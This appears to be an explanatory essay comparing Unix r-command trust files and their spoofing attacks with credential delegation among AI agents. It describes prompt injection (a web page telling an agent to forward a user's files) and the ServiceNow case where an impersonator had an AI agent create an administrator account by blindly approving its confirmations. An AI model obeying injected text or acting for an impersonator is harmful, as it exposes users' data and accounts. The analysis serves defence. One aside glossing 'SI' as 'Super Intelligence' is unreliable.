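# Host-based trust files and AI agents: what the failures of .rhosts and hosts.equiv predict for agents that inherit credentials from peers

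## Passwordless access between computers and between AI agents

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the Berkeley r-commands, a set of programs for the Unix operating system, in the early 1980s. Three of them, rlogin, rsh and rcp, let someone on one computer log in to another, run a command there or copy files between the two without typing a password. The second computer allowed this if a trust file on its own disk listed the first. Most sites later abandoned the arrangement because anyone who could impersonate a listed computer could get in just as easily. A similar arrangement is now developing among AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools and accounts. Agents also need access to one another's resources when nobody is present to type a password.

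### The r-commands at Berkeley

In 1983, a user with accounts under the same name on two Berkeley machines, ucbkim and ucbmonet, could log in to ucbkim and type `rsh ucbmonet cat results`. The contents of the file "results" on ucbmonet would appear on the screen without a request for a password. According to its manual page, *RSH(1C)*, rsh had no provision for giving a password with a command. The command worked because /etc/hosts.equiv, a short text file on ucbmonet, listed ucbkim. *Installing/Operating 4.2BSD* (1983), the installation manual for that year's Berkeley release of Unix, prints the file much as Berkeley used it, with ten machine names, one to a line.

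The r-commands date from 1982, though sources give dates from 1981 to 1983. The early date is that of 4.1BSD, which was released in June 1981 and did not include them. *Bug fixes and changes in 4.2BSD* (Leffler, 1983) lists rlogin, rsh and rcp as new since that release. They were first distributed in April 1982 with an interim system called 4.1a, according to *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (McKusick, 1999), an account by a member of the Berkeley group. The source file *rcmd.c* (1982), dated 2 April of that year, already contains the routine that looks up a remote user in the trust files. Most users outside Berkeley first encountered the commands a year or more later, after the general release of 4.2BSD in August 1983.

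Bill Joy and Sam Leffler led the networking work under a contract with DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA wanted its researchers' machines to join the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. Once the networking code ran, the group needed simple programs to give local users access to remote machines. McKusick writes that they meant these programs, the r-commands, as "temporary tools" to be replaced later by something more reasonable.

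The programs were convenient, especially for unattended work, because rsh let scripts run commands on other machines without anyone typing a password. Leffler points out that two copies of tar, the Unix archiving program, joined through a remote shell could move large amounts of data across a network. Users who added one directory to their search path could also leave out "rsh" and use a local machine's name as the command.

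This design was sensible on the network Berkeley built it for. The installation manual describes the machines in hosts.equiv as trusted, or as under "a single administrative control". UC Berkeley's *rlogin.1* (1989), a manual page, describes them as machines that share account names. The same name on ucbkim and ucbmonet meant the same person only because the people who assigned names on the two machines coordinated with each other, or were the same people. In a 1988 exchange on Usenet, an early discussion network, preserved under the title *rlogin*, Chris Rhodes asked whether users could get into a stranger's account on a neighbouring machine just by having their own administrator change their login name. The reply was that they could, if the neighbouring machine's trust file listed their own machine. The software did not prevent this, so protection depended on administrators refusing such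 requests.

There were also few machines to administer. UC Berkeley's *Client/Server Model* (1986), a programming tutorial, reproduces a status listing of the local network that shows 18 machines, 13 of them running, with 46 users in total. All ten machines from the trust file appear in the listing. *Trusted Hosts*, a 1995 security column by Farrow, puts the ARPAnet at only about 200 sites in the early 1980s. Farrow otherwise criticizes the r-commands, but grants that they had one real security advantage, which was that an eavesdropper could not collect a password because none crossed the network.

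The software then spread to sites where these conditions did not hold. Bootleg copies of 4.1a circulated before 4.2BSD was ready. By McKusick's figures, 4.2BSD had more than 1,000 site licences within eighteen months of its release, and most Unix vendors shipped it rather than AT&T's commercial version. According to the installation manual, new sites could use Berkeley's own entries in the network files as examples. The mechanism was still in daily use in 1995. A listing in UnixWorld Online's *Internet Security* shows a user on a machine called daisy typing `rlogin violet` and getting violet's usual greeting, with the time of the last login, without a password prompt.

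### Terms for describing access

A few words from computer security make it possible to take the arrangement apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Establishing who is making a request | A mail service checks a password before it treats a visitor as the owner of the mailbox. |
| Authorization | Deciding what the party making a request may do | The owner may read the mailbox but may not change the service's settings. |
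| Credential | Something a requester presents as evidence of identity or of a right | A password, or a certificate signed by an employer. |
| Bearer credential | A token or key that works for whoever holds it | Anyone who copies an access token out of a log file can open the mailbox with it. |
| Standing permission | A grant that stays valid until someone removes it, whatever task it was made for | A contractor's door card still works a year after the contract ended. |
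| Delegation | Giving another party authority to act on one's behalf | A manager lets an assistant book travel on the manager's account. |

The r-commands combined authentication with authorization. Oracle's manual for its version of Unix defines authentication as "establishing who you are" and treats the trust file as one way of doing it, an alternative to the password prompt. But the same line of the file that authenticated a visitor also allowed them to do everything the owner of the local account could do.

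A request accepted through a trust file also carried no ordinary credential, such as a password or token. The user on ucbkim presented only a name and the address of a machine, so nobody had to keep a secret safe, but ucbmonet had no secret to check.

### AI agents and the protocols between them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when other software lets its output have effects. That software sends the model a person's request together with a description of the available tools. The model writes out a call to one of them, say a search of a mailbox, and the software runs the call with a credential for that mailbox and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the task is done. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of the standards agency NIST, stresses in NCCoE's *Software and SI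 Agent Identity and Authorization* that such systems take decisions and act "with limited human supervision". (The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses where its concept paper has "AI".)

Agents also hand work to other agents. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to reconcile last month's travel expenses, and the agent passes the search for receipts to a peer agent that specialises in documents. The peer agent needs access to the worker's file store. It may have its own account there, or the first agent may pass on the token it received from the worker, which works because a bearer credential is valid for whoever holds it. The file store then receives a valid token with no indication of the route it took. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two pieces of information the file store would need: who acts on whose behalf, which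 it calls identity binding, and how much authority each agent received.

A hand-written list of ten names would cover few of the machine identities in a typical enterprise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites surveys by the security company CyberArk that put these at several dozen for every human identity. CyberArk sells products for managing machine identities, so the figure may be too high, but even a fraction of it would be more than an administrator could keep in mind.

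Two protocols carry most of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects an agent to tools, data and applications, and McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls it the standard method. The AI company Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to an industry consortium that OpenAI also backs (SiliconANGLE, *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements*, 2026). In 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent, or A2A, which connects agents to one another. An agent using A2A publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do, so that other agents can find it and send it work.

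MCP and A2A both seem to address agent identity to some extent, although *AIP* (2026), a March paper that proposes its own protocol, claims that they define how agents communicate but not who they are. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, describes MCP as working with OAuth 2.1, a widely used scheme that lets a person give one program access to an account at another service without revealing the password. *VET Your Agent* (2025) counts A2A among the systems that attach cryptographic credentials to an agent's network address, and the July 2026 update to MCP tightened authentication further. *AIP* also makes a narrower criticism that is harder to dismiss. It argues that when agent A delegates a task to agent B, neither protocol has a mechanism to verify that A had the authority to give, limit what B may do with it, or record the handover.

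Prompt injection, which has no counterpart in the Unix story, is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a web page that an agent opens while looking for receipts might contain an instruction to forward the worker's files to a stranger, and the model may comply.

It may comply because the model receives everything in one stream. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a proposal that attributes the problem to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Transformers process tool definitions and user instructions as the same kind of tokens (units of text), although the two have quite different consequences for security.

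### Four separable design choices

The r-commands are often remembered as a single mistake. They combined at least four decisions:

1. **Accept a claimed identity.** The server acted on a user name and a machine's name or address that arrived with the request, without cryptographic proof of either.
2. **Grant access permanently.** A line in a trust file had no expiry date and no stated purpose. It worked until someone deleted it.
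3. **Grant the whole account.** A user who came to read one file could also delete all the others in the account.
4. **Let access chain onward.** From ucbmonet the visitor could continue to any machine whose trust file listed ucbmonet, including machines that did not list ucbkim.

Berkeley could have changed any one of these choices and kept the rest. The same installation manual describes uucp, an older system for exchanging files and commands, mostly over telephone lines. In 4.2BSD, uucp had a file called L.cmds that controlled which commands a remote site could run. The third choice was therefore not technically necessary, since Berkeley shipped a narrower kind of access on the same tape. The first choice later changed on its own. Farrow reports that by 1995 newer versions of the r-commands could use Kerberos, a system that proves identity with secret keys, but an rlogin session that began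 with Kerberos still opened the entire account.

For AI agents, each of the four choices needs its own answer. The first looks the most avoidable, because an organisation can issue every running program a cryptographic identity. But *VET Your Agent* argues that the current schemes, including A2A, all assume an honest host, meaning that the computer running the agent does not forge the agent's actions. Berkeley's trust files depended on much the same assumption. The second choice, permanent grants, is already common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that most organisations give their programs long-lived credentials with standing permissions that nobody reviews, and warns against handling agents the same way. The third could return as in the receipts example, where a worker's token that opens the whole file store would let the peer agent open it too. Chaining may turn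 out worse than it was on Unix, because people want agents partly so that they can delegate to other agents. One proposal covered in the *Balkanization* review includes a formal argument that a single unverifiable agent in a chain of delegation undermines verification for every agent after it.

The question is which of these four choices recur when AI agents grant each other permissions and pass on credentials, and what follows where they do. Prompt injection limits the comparison with Unix. The r-command server ran the same fixed check on every request, and no wording in a file could make it do anything else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that an agent chooses its actions at runtime from inputs its developer never saw. It can prove its identity, hold only the permissions it needs, and still send the receipts to the wrong person because of a sentence on a web page.

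## How an r-command server decided whom to admit

An r-command server ran the same check on every request, relying on the network address of the calling machine and a user name that the machine sent. In the April 1982 version of *rcmd.c*, the check takes up about thirty lines of code. A decade of repairs made it roughly five times as long, but it still relied on the address and user name.

### One request, step by step

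Suppose ruth has an account under that name on both ucbkim and ucbmonet, and types `rsh ucbmonet cat results` on ucbkim. Rsh looks up ucbmonet's network address and then picks a port for its own end of the connection. A port is a number that tells apart the connections a machine has open at once. Unix reserves the ports below 1024 for root, the administrator's account, which can do anything on the machine. Rsh takes the first free one it finds, counting down from 1023 towards 512. It can do this even though ruth is not root, because Unix runs rsh with root's rights whoever starts it.

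Once connected, rsh sends four short strings: the number of a second port for error messages, ruth's login name on ucbkim, the name of the account she wants on ucbmonet, and the command. The server on ucbmonet then works through a sequence that UC Berkeley's *rshd* (1993), its manual page, sets out in detail. In outline:

1. The server checks that the caller's port lies between 512 and 1023, and drops the connection if it does not.
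2. It reads the second port number and, unless that is zero, opens another connection back to ucbkim for error messages.
3. It takes the caller's address from the connection and asks the name service, which translates between addresses and machine names, for the matching name. If the name is in the server's own domain (the group of machines whose names share an ending, such as berkeley.edu), the server also looks up the addresses listed for that name. It hangs up with the message "Host address mismatch" if the caller's address is not among them.
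4. It reads the two user names, of at most 16 characters each, and the command.
5. It calls a library routine named ruserok(), which consults the trust files.
6. If the routine approves, the server sends back a zero byte and runs the command as ruth. If not, it sends "Permission denied" and closes the connection.

An rlogin request is similar. *BSD Rlogin* (Kantor, 1991) lists the strings the client sends: an empty string, the user's name on the client, the account name on the server, and the terminal's type and speed. In its example, the user bostic asks for the account kbostic.

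The rlogin and rsh servers respond differently when the check fails. According to UC Berkeley's *rlogind* (1993), the rlogin server prompts for a login as it would on an ordinary terminal, so an honest user at worst has to type a password. Rsh and rcp fail, so a site has to set up trust before anyone can use them, as Farrow points out. The source code in *rlogind.c*, from Berkeley's Computer Systems Research Group (CSRG), shows that when the check succeeds, the rlogin server starts the standard login program with the option `-f` and the account name. Login then skips the password.

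The server in UC Berkeley's *rshd.c* (1989) bypasses the trust files in one case, admitting a caller to any account with an empty password regardless of what ruserok() would have decided. This exception makes some sense, because such an account was already open to anyone who could reach a login prompt.

### The ruserok() routine

The pseudocode below follows the June 1992 version of *rcmd.c*. "Account" is the account that the caller wants on the server.

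```
may_enter(caller_address, caller_name, account):

    if account is not root:
        for each line in /etc/hosts.equiv:
            if matches(line): return YES

    if account does not exist or has no .rhosts file: return NO
    if .rhosts is not a regular file: return NO
    if the owner of .rhosts is neither account nor root: return NO
    if anyone besides the owner can write to .rhosts: return NO

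    for each line in .rhosts:
        if matches(line): return YES
    return NO

matches(line):
    host = first word on the line
    user = second word, or account if there is no second word
    return (caller_address is one of host's addresses)
           and (caller_name equals user)
```

The exception for root applies to any request for the root account, whoever makes it. Nobody can enter that account through hosts.equiv; the caller needs a line in root's own .rhosts. The 1982 routine had no such exception, so a line reading `ucbkim` in ucbmonet's hosts.equiv would have let root on ucbkim enter ucbmonet as root. Some later systems restricted root further. Xinuos, which sells a commercial Unix, requires that other users be unable to read root's .rhosts, and the rlogin server from QNX, a maker of operating systems for embedded devices, always requires a password for root. Oracle advises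 administrators to ban all .rhosts files except possibly root's, which network backups might need.

The checks on the file itself guard against changes by a third party. If omar could write to ruth's .rhosts, omar could add a line and enter ruth's account. The 1982 routine did not check for this. By January 1989, *rcmd.c* rejected a .rhosts file that belonged to the wrong person or that others could write to, and the 1992 version also rejected symbolic links, which are files that point to another file. Berkeley's code never applied these tests to hosts.equiv, presumably because only an administrator should have been able to change it. IBM's version of Unix, AIX, does ignore either trust file if anyone but the owner can write to it, according to IBM's *hosts.equiv File Format for TCP/IP*.

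The server checked hosts.equiv first and stopped if it found a match, so ruth's .rhosts could let more people into her account but could not keep out anyone already admitted through hosts.equiv. The administrator could start the server with the option `-l` to make it ignore every .rhosts file except root's. Without that option, any user could open their account to outsiders, and the administrator might never find out.

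### What each line of a trust file allowed

Berkeley's routine accepted two kinds of line, a machine name alone or a machine name followed by a user name. Sun, IBM and others added wildcards, negative entries and netgroups. A netgroup is a named list of machines or users that a site keeps in a central database, so one line can cover everything on the list.

In the table, ruth, omar and lena each have an account under the same name on both ucbkim and ucbmonet. The netgroup "staff" lists omar and lena. The line in each row is the only one in its file, and every request goes to ucbmonet.

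| Line | In ucbmonet's /etc/hosts.equiv | In ruth's ~/.rhosts on ucbmonet |
|---|---|---|
| `ucbkim` | Ruth, omar and lena can each enter their own account from ucbkim. | Only ruth can enter, from ucbkim, and only her own account. |
| `ucbkim omar` | Omar can enter the accounts of ruth, omar and lena, and every other account except root, from ucbkim. | Omar can enter ruth's account from ucbkim. |
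| `ucbkim +@staff` | Omar and lena can each enter every account except root from ucbkim. | Omar and lena can enter ruth's account from ucbkim. |
| `-ucbkim` | Nobody can enter from ucbkim without a password, though on some systems a user's .rhosts can override this. | Nobody can enter ruth's account from ucbkim without a password, unless hosts.equiv admits them. |
| `+` | Anyone on any machine can enter the account that has the same name as their own, except root. | Anyone called ruth, on any machine, can enter ruth's account. |
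| `+ +` | Anyone on any machine can enter every account except root. | Anyone on any machine can enter ruth's account. |

In the second row, adding "omar" to the line `ucbkim` in hosts.equiv gives omar every account but root, although it looks like a way to narrow access from everyone on ucbkim to one person. The same addition is harmless enough in a .rhosts file, because that file covers only one account. In the pseudocode, the routine compares the caller's name with the account name only if the line has no second word, which limits each caller to their own account. If there is a second word, the routine compares the caller's name with that word instead and ignores the account name.

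Even the manuals give wrong examples of what a `hosts.equiv` line that names a user permits. *hosts.equiv, .rhosts*, the manual page in OpenBSD, a present-day descendant of Berkeley Unix, gives an example in which the named user may log in only under the same name, but later warns that such a user may log in as anyone. The source code supports the warning. IBM's page offers `amethyst gregory` as the way to admit only gregory from the machine amethyst, after a note that lines of this kind open every account except root. An administrator who copied the example without reading the note would grant far more access than intended.

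Negative entries were no more dependable, because their meaning varied between systems. The Linux Documentation Project's *Configuring the r Commands* says that if hosts.equiv contains a line such as `-ucbkim`, everyone on ucbkim must give a password, regardless of users' .rhosts files. OmniOS's *hosts.equiv, rhosts* says that a .rhosts entry can override such a line on OmniOS, a descendant of Sun's Solaris. OpenBSD's routine skips negative entries. A file that consists of `-ucbkim` followed by `+` would therefore deny ucbkim passwordless access on the Linux system but allow it on OpenBSD.

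The order of lines could also undo a negative entry, because on most systems the first matching line decided the outcome. To admit the staff netgroup from ucbkim but not lena, an administrator had to put `ucbkim -lena` above `ucbkim +@staff`. If the lines were reversed, the server matched lena as a member of the group and never reached the line that excluded her.

The difference between `+` and `+ +` in hosts.equiv is smaller in practice than it looks in the table. A single plus sign still requires the caller's name to match the account, but anyone who runs their own machine can create a user called omar on it. Farrow reports that Sun exposed a great many sites by shipping every release of SunOS up to 4.1.4, the latest in 1995, with a hosts.equiv file that contained a single plus sign, because this made new workstations easier to use on a network. All of those workstations had standard accounts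 such as "bin", which an intruder could enter from anywhere by calling as bin. Linux later restricted the wildcard. According to the manual page *hosts.equiv*, its newer login system treats a plus sign by itself as a wildcard only if the administrator has put the word "promiscuous" in a separate configuration file.

### Two claims, checked differently

To admit a user under a line such as `ucbkim omar`, the server accepted two claims, one about the machine and one about the user, rather than identifying the person. It had much less evidence for the claim about the user.

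The server took the calling machine's identity from the source address of the connection and matched it against the trust file. At first it converted the address to a name and compared the names as text. By June 1992 the routine instead looked up each name in the file and checked whether the caller's address was among the results. According to a comment in the code, a file with only numeric addresses removes the need to trust a name server. These checks were weak, but the server did at least compare what it received with something the caller had not typed.

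The calling machine sent the user name as a string of up to 16 characters. If ucbkim sent "omar", ucbmonet treated the caller as omar. The server had no list of ucbkim's users and did not check with ucbkim whether omar was logged in. OpenBSD's manual page warns that the server receives the remote user name "unchecked for validity" and recommends the mechanism only where every machine is completely trusted.

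The user names in a trust file therefore restrict users only when their machine reports names correctly. Anyone who controls ucbkim can send any name the file lists. When ruth's .rhosts contains `ucbkim omar`, she has in effect opened her account to omar and to everyone with root on ucbkim, even though the file doesn't list those root users.

Requests between AI agents contain the same two claims. In the earlier example, where an agent passes the search for receipts to a peer agent, the peer might use a cryptographic key to prove to the file store which program it is. That would settle the claim about the machine far better than a network address did, but it would not show that the peer is acting for a particular office worker. If the file store accepts that second claim merely because the peer is on an approved list, it is relying on the peer as ucbmonet relied on ucbkim.

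### What a reserved port was supposed to prove

Berkeley's designers gave the server some protection against false user names. Suppose that omar, an ordinary user on ucbkim, wrote a program that connected to ucbmonet and sent the name "ruth". Only root can use a reserved port, meaning one below 1024, as another manual page, Debian's *rcmd.3*, explains. Omar's program would therefore have to connect from a higher port, and ucbmonet would close the connection. To connect from a reserved port, omar would have to use the rsh or rlogin that the administrator had installed. Those programs got the user's name from the operating system, not from the user, and would send "omar".

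*An Overview of TCP/IP* (1994), a chapter from a book on network security, similarly says the intent was to let other systems trust what arrived from such a port. The client relied on the rule too. When ucbmonet opened the second connection for error messages, rsh on ucbkim rejected it unless it came from a port between 512 and 1023.

A low port number is therefore evidence that a program with root's rights opened the connection. On a shared machine where a few staff held root and dozens of people did not, requiring one stopped those dozens from impersonating one another, which was probably the main risk on Berkeley's own network.

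A low port number is useful evidence only if the attacker is not root on the calling machine. The owner of a workstation is root on it, and can run a program from port 1023 that sends any user name. Personal computers of the time did not reserve low ports for root, since they had one user and no separate administrator. The restriction is a Unix convention that the network protocol does not require, and *An Overview of TCP/IP* calls it "meaningless on single-user machines such as PCs". The chapter concludes that a site should accept rlogin and rsh calls only from machines that enforce the restriction. A server could not identify those machines by port number, because 1023 looks the same from a well-run university computer and from a PC in a student's room. The administrator had to know which machines deserved trust before writing the file, and keep that knowledge up to date as machines changed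 hands.

### The assumptions behind the decision

Berkeley documented the weakness. The 1993 manual pages for both servers state, under the heading "Bugs", that the procedure assumes the integrity of every client machine and of the network between them. They call this "insecure, but … useful in an 'open' environment". Taken apart, the decision to admit someone rests on three assumptions:

1. **Source addresses are honest.** The server treats a connection from ucbkim's address as a connection from ucbkim. The internet's basic protocol does not guarantee this, because a machine can put any source address on the packets it sends. Carrying on a whole connection under a false address is harder, though attackers found ways to do it.
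2. **Name lookups are honest.** A trust file usually lists names, while a connection carries only an address, so the server depends on whoever runs the name service to link the two. The operator of the records for a block of addresses can attach any name to them, including the name of a trusted machine. The second lookup in step 3 catches the simplest version of this trick, but Berkeley's rsh server made that lookup only for names in its own domain unless the administrator turned on an option to check them all.
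3. **The administrator of every listed machine is honest and competent.** That person has to keep root away from everyone else, enforce the rule about ports, keep intruders out, and give the name "ruth" to the same ruth who has an account on the server. For `+`, the assumption covers every administrator of every machine that can reach the server.

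## Names and addresses accepted as proof of identity

Berkeley's servers identified callers by network address, so attackers could pose as a trusted machine without breaking into one. They could forge its address, or call from their own address and attach the trusted machine's name to it.

### Forging an address without seeing the replies

*A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software* (Morris, 1985) described the first method eighteen months after the general release of 4.2BSD. The attack works because neither 4.2BSD nor the internet's protocols let the receiver find out where a packet really came from.

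Anyone with root on some machine could send a single packet with a false address. Opening a whole connection was harder. The r-commands use TCP, the protocol that turns separate packets into a reliable two-way connection, and TCP begins with an exchange of three messages called the three-way handshake. Each side picks an initial sequence number, from which it then counts the data it sends. A genuine call from ucbkim to ucbmonet might begin like this:

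1. Ucbkim sends a connection request with its own initial number, say 5,000.
2. Ucbmonet replies with its own initial number, say 10,000, and acknowledges ucbkim's by returning 5,001.
3. Ucbkim returns 10,001, and the connection is open.

A forger on a third machine can send the first message with ucbkim's address on it. But ucbmonet replies to the real ucbkim, so the forger never sees the number 10,000 and does not know what to return. The designers of TCP meant sequence numbers to keep data in order, but here the numbers also roughly test whether the caller can receive packets at the address it claims.

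The test was weak because 4.2BSD chose its numbers predictably. It kept one counter for all connections, adding 128 every second and 64 for every new connection. A forger could open an ordinary connection to ucbmonet, note the number in the reply, and expect the next connection to get a number 64 higher. The guess failed only if the once-a-second increase happened or someone else connected in between.

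The remaining obstacle was that ucbkim would send a reset message when it received a reply to a connection request it had not made, and ucbmonet would then drop the connection. Morris found a way to prevent the reset. A port on which a server accepts connections has a short queue for those still opening, and when that queue was full, 4.2BSD silently discarded further packets for opening connections. The forger therefore filled such a queue on ucbkim and forged packets that appeared to come from that port, so that ucbkim would discard ucbmonet's replies without sending a reset.

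Put together, the attack on ucbmonet ran as follows:

1. Send connection requests to a port on ucbkim until its queue is full.
2. Open a real connection to ucbmonet and note its initial sequence number.
3. Send a connection request to ucbmonet's rsh port, with ucbkim's address and the blocked port as the source.
4. Without waiting to see the reply, acknowledge the number that ucbmonet must have sent.
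5. Send a user name and a command, which ucbmonet runs as if they had come from ucbkim.

The forger saw no output, but one command that changed a file could be enough to leave the machine permanently open. Morris reports that the scheme worked "fairly reliably". The rule about reserved ports did not help, because the forger also fills in the port number. A server that required a port between 512 and 1023 would have refused port 21, which Morris used in his example, but port 513, where the rlogin server listens, would have worked just as well.

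Morris doubted that random sequence numbers would do more than make the forger's job "somewhat harder", since a forger could open any number of test connections and look for a pattern. He preferred to trust only machines on the same physical network, and to have its gateways reject packets that arrived from outside with source addresses inside the network.

Following the TCP standard more closely would not have solved the problem either. The standard specifies a counter that advances about 250,000 times a second. Bellovin calculates in *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*, a reprint of his 1989 paper with later comments, that a forger who can predict a packet's travel time to within 10 milliseconds has only about 2,500 possible numbers to try. At five seconds a try, the forger has a reasonable chance of success in about two hours and is almost certain to succeed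 within a day.

### False answers from the name service

In the second method, the attacker used false name service records. Early versions of the server looked up the caller's address in the name service and searched the trust file for the name it returned. An attacker who controlled the records for that address could make that name ucbkim, without forging packets or guessing. Bellovin writes that "the attacker simply needs to lie". The intruder also received ucbmonet's replies, which made this method more useful than Morris's one-way connection.

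Bellovin (1995), in *Using the Domain Name System for System Break-ins*, credits P.V. Mockapetris with first noticing the weakness. After Bellovin reported it, Berkeley added a second lookup, from the name back to its addresses. This lookup exposed a simple false claim to the name ucbkim, because Berkeley, not the attacker, controlled the records that turn that name into an address. Vixie (1995), in *DNS and BIND Security Issues*, dates the change to about 1989 and calls it "a giant step forward".

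The second lookup still depended on the name servers giving correct answers. Vixie's group maintained BIND, the program that ran a large part of the name service. BIND saved every record in a reply for reuse, including records unrelated to the question. An attacker could answer a question about their own domain and include a false address for ucbkim, after which both lookups would agree. Vixie had studied successful break-ins as well as the code, and concluded that "name based authentication is inherently insecure".

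Some administrators trusted such repairs too much. According to a message on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, the false-name attack was common knowledge by mid-1991. Wietse Venema soon updated a program that screens incoming connections, adding an option that offered "protection against rlogin and rsh attacks". Administrators installed the updated program, but the attacks still worked.

### The attack on Shimomura's machines

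The first known use of the method came nearly ten years after Morris's paper, on 25 December 1994 according to Farrow's *Sequence Number Attacks*. The victim was Tsutomu Shimomura, a computational physicist at the San Diego Supercomputer Center who also worked on security. Shimomura's home network near San Diego was recording its own traffic and sending the logs to another site. *Technical details of the attack described by Markoff in NYT* (Shimomura, 1995) uses these logs to reconstruct the attack almost packet by packet.

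The attack involved three machines, which Shimomura calls "server", "x-terminal" (a diskless workstation that depended on server) and "target", apparently the one the attacker wanted.

The attacker began by trying to find out which machines trusted each other. At 14:09, someone with root on a machine called toad.com sent seven queries to the three computers, using ordinary Unix tools that show who is logged in, which disks a machine shares and which network services it runs. The queries took about two and a half minutes. They did not reveal the contents of any trust file, but a workstation that relied on a server for its disk probably trusted that server, and the attacker acted on this guess.

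The rest followed Morris's outline:

- **14:18:22.** Thirty connection requests from an unused address reached server's rlogin port, number 513. Server answered eight of them before its queue was full.
- **14:18:25.** Twenty requests from a machine at Loyola University of Chicago reached x-terminal's rsh port. Each reply contained an initial sequence number exactly 128,000 higher than the one before.
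- **14:18:36.** A connection request with server's address on it reached x-terminal. Half a second later came an acknowledgement of 2,024,384,001. The last number the attacker had seen was 2,024,256,000, so this was the next step of 128,000, plus one.
- **14:18:37.** The attacker sent an rsh command as root, in three packets with 32 bytes of data between them.
- **14:18:52.** After closing the false connection, the attacker cancelled the thirty requests, and server could accept calls again.

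Less than 16 seconds after the first forged packet, the command added the line `+ +` to root's .rhosts file on x-terminal. From then on, anyone on any machine could log in there as root without forging anything. The attacker then installed a module in x-terminal's operating system and, at about 14:51, used it to take over a login session that was already open from x-terminal to target. A stronger login check on target would not have prevented this, because the session's owner had already logged in.

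Bellovin names Kevin Mitnick as the attacker. In a note on a copy of Shimomura's account, Peter Dordal adds that Mitnick had broken into the Loyola machine to avoid being traced.

The increments on x-terminal were far larger than in 4.2BSD but just as regular. Berkeley had raised the rate from 128 a second to 125,000 in 4.3BSD, the next release, a change Bellovin called "meaningless" in a 1989 paper. Farrow regards the trust between the two machines as the real weakness, and he seems right. Predictable numbers let the attacker deliver 32 bytes to x-terminal, but x-terminal ran them as root only because it accepted server's address as proof of identity.

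### Filters, better numbers and the recommended cure

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of security incidents, published a warning in January 1995. The center listed the r-commands among the vulnerable services and advised sites to have their routers drop any packet that arrived from outside with an inside address, much as Morris had proposed. It also suggested comparing logs to detect an attack afterwards. The victim's log would show a remote command with no matching entry in the supposed caller's log.

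Router filtering protected only sites that trusted no outside machines. Bellovin (1995), in *More on the new CERT advisory*, calls address-based authentication "a disaster waiting to happen" and points out that a router cannot recognise a forged outside address, so any user could make a site vulnerable again by adding a single .rhosts line that named an outside machine.

The attacks soon became common. CERT Coordination Center's *Heads-Up to Network Service Providers* (1995) counted 170 reports of address forgery within a few weeks. At least 80 of the targets were name servers, routers and similar equipment, and most of the attacks had succeeded.

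In May 1996 a technical memo known as RFC 1948 offered a repair to TCP itself. Bellovin (1996), in *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks*, proposed that each machine calculate its initial sequence numbers as

`ISN = M + F(localhost, localport, remotehost, remoteport)`

Here M is a counter that advances every four microseconds, and F is a cryptographic hash, a function whose output nobody can work out without knowing the whole input. That input combines the connection's addresses and ports with a secret that never leaves the machine, so each combination of addresses and ports has its own starting point. An attacker at Loyola could still open test connections to x-terminal, but the replies would show only the numbers for connections from Loyola, which do not help predict those for connections from server. Purely random numbers would have been simpler, but the numbers for any one pair of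 ports must keep rising so that TCP does not accept a stray packet from an old connection as part of a new one.

In the memo, Bellovin acknowledges that this achieves little, since someone who can read the traffic between two machines can also read the sequence numbers. He calls good numbers "a palliative measure" at best and cryptographic authentication "the right answer", but he expected the latter to take a long time to deploy. Even good sequence numbers were adopted slowly. Bellovin later complained that many systems added random increments instead, which tend to average out and leave the attacker a fairly narrow range to search.

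The fault lay in Berkeley's programs rather than in the TCP/IP standards. Critics had objected that the 1989 paper confused the two, and Bellovin concedes in the same comments that the use of addresses as proof of identity "was peculiar to Berkeley's software". No TCP/IP standard had recommended it. The standards defined sequence numbers to keep data in order, but Berkeley's programs relied on them for security, which they were never guaranteed to provide.

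### An email address as proof at ServiceNow

Others besides Berkeley did this. *Attack Class*, a paper on address spoofing from the University of California, Davis, notes that many network services used names or addresses "for both identification and authentication". The research aimed to describe such attacks in terms general enough to predict new ones. Several new attacks of this kind have since appeared in software for AI agents.

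The closest parallel comes from ServiceNow, whose platform large organisations use for tasks such as IT support requests. Its chatbot accepts messages from outside programs such as Slack. Like an rsh request, each message includes a claim about which program is calling and which user it is calling for. In 2025 ServiceNow added connections of this kind for outside AI agents. The calling program had to present a fixed secret, and it identified the user by email address.

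AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello found the flaw, reports that neither check offered much protection. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could pose as an approved program at any of them. A caller with the secret could then give any employee's email address, and the platform treated everything that followed as coming from that employee. It required no password or second factor and bypassed the customer's own login system.

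AppOmni considers this a fairly small risk on its own, partly because the replies went to a fixed address where the attacker could not read them. It became serious because ServiceNow also supplied an AI agent that could create records anywhere in the system. Posing as an administrator, Costello had this agent create a new account with full administrative rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each step. Costello could not see the question, but waited eight to ten seconds and sent an approval.

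The confirmation failed, like the handshake in 1985, because the correct answer was predictable. Morris's forger could acknowledge a message without seeing it, and the correct answer to a request for approval is even easier to predict. Such a confirmation can catch an agent's mistake if a real administrator reads it, but it cannot expose an impostor, because the impostor already controls the channel it travels over.

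AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secret and removing the agent. MITRE's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but the company sells protection for ServiceNow customers, so the claim calls for some caution. AppOmni also recommends a second factor whenever an outside identity is linked to an account. This advice is sound because, although a new secret makes it harder to pose as an approved program, an email address still proves nothing about the user.

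### Connections that seemed to come from the same machine

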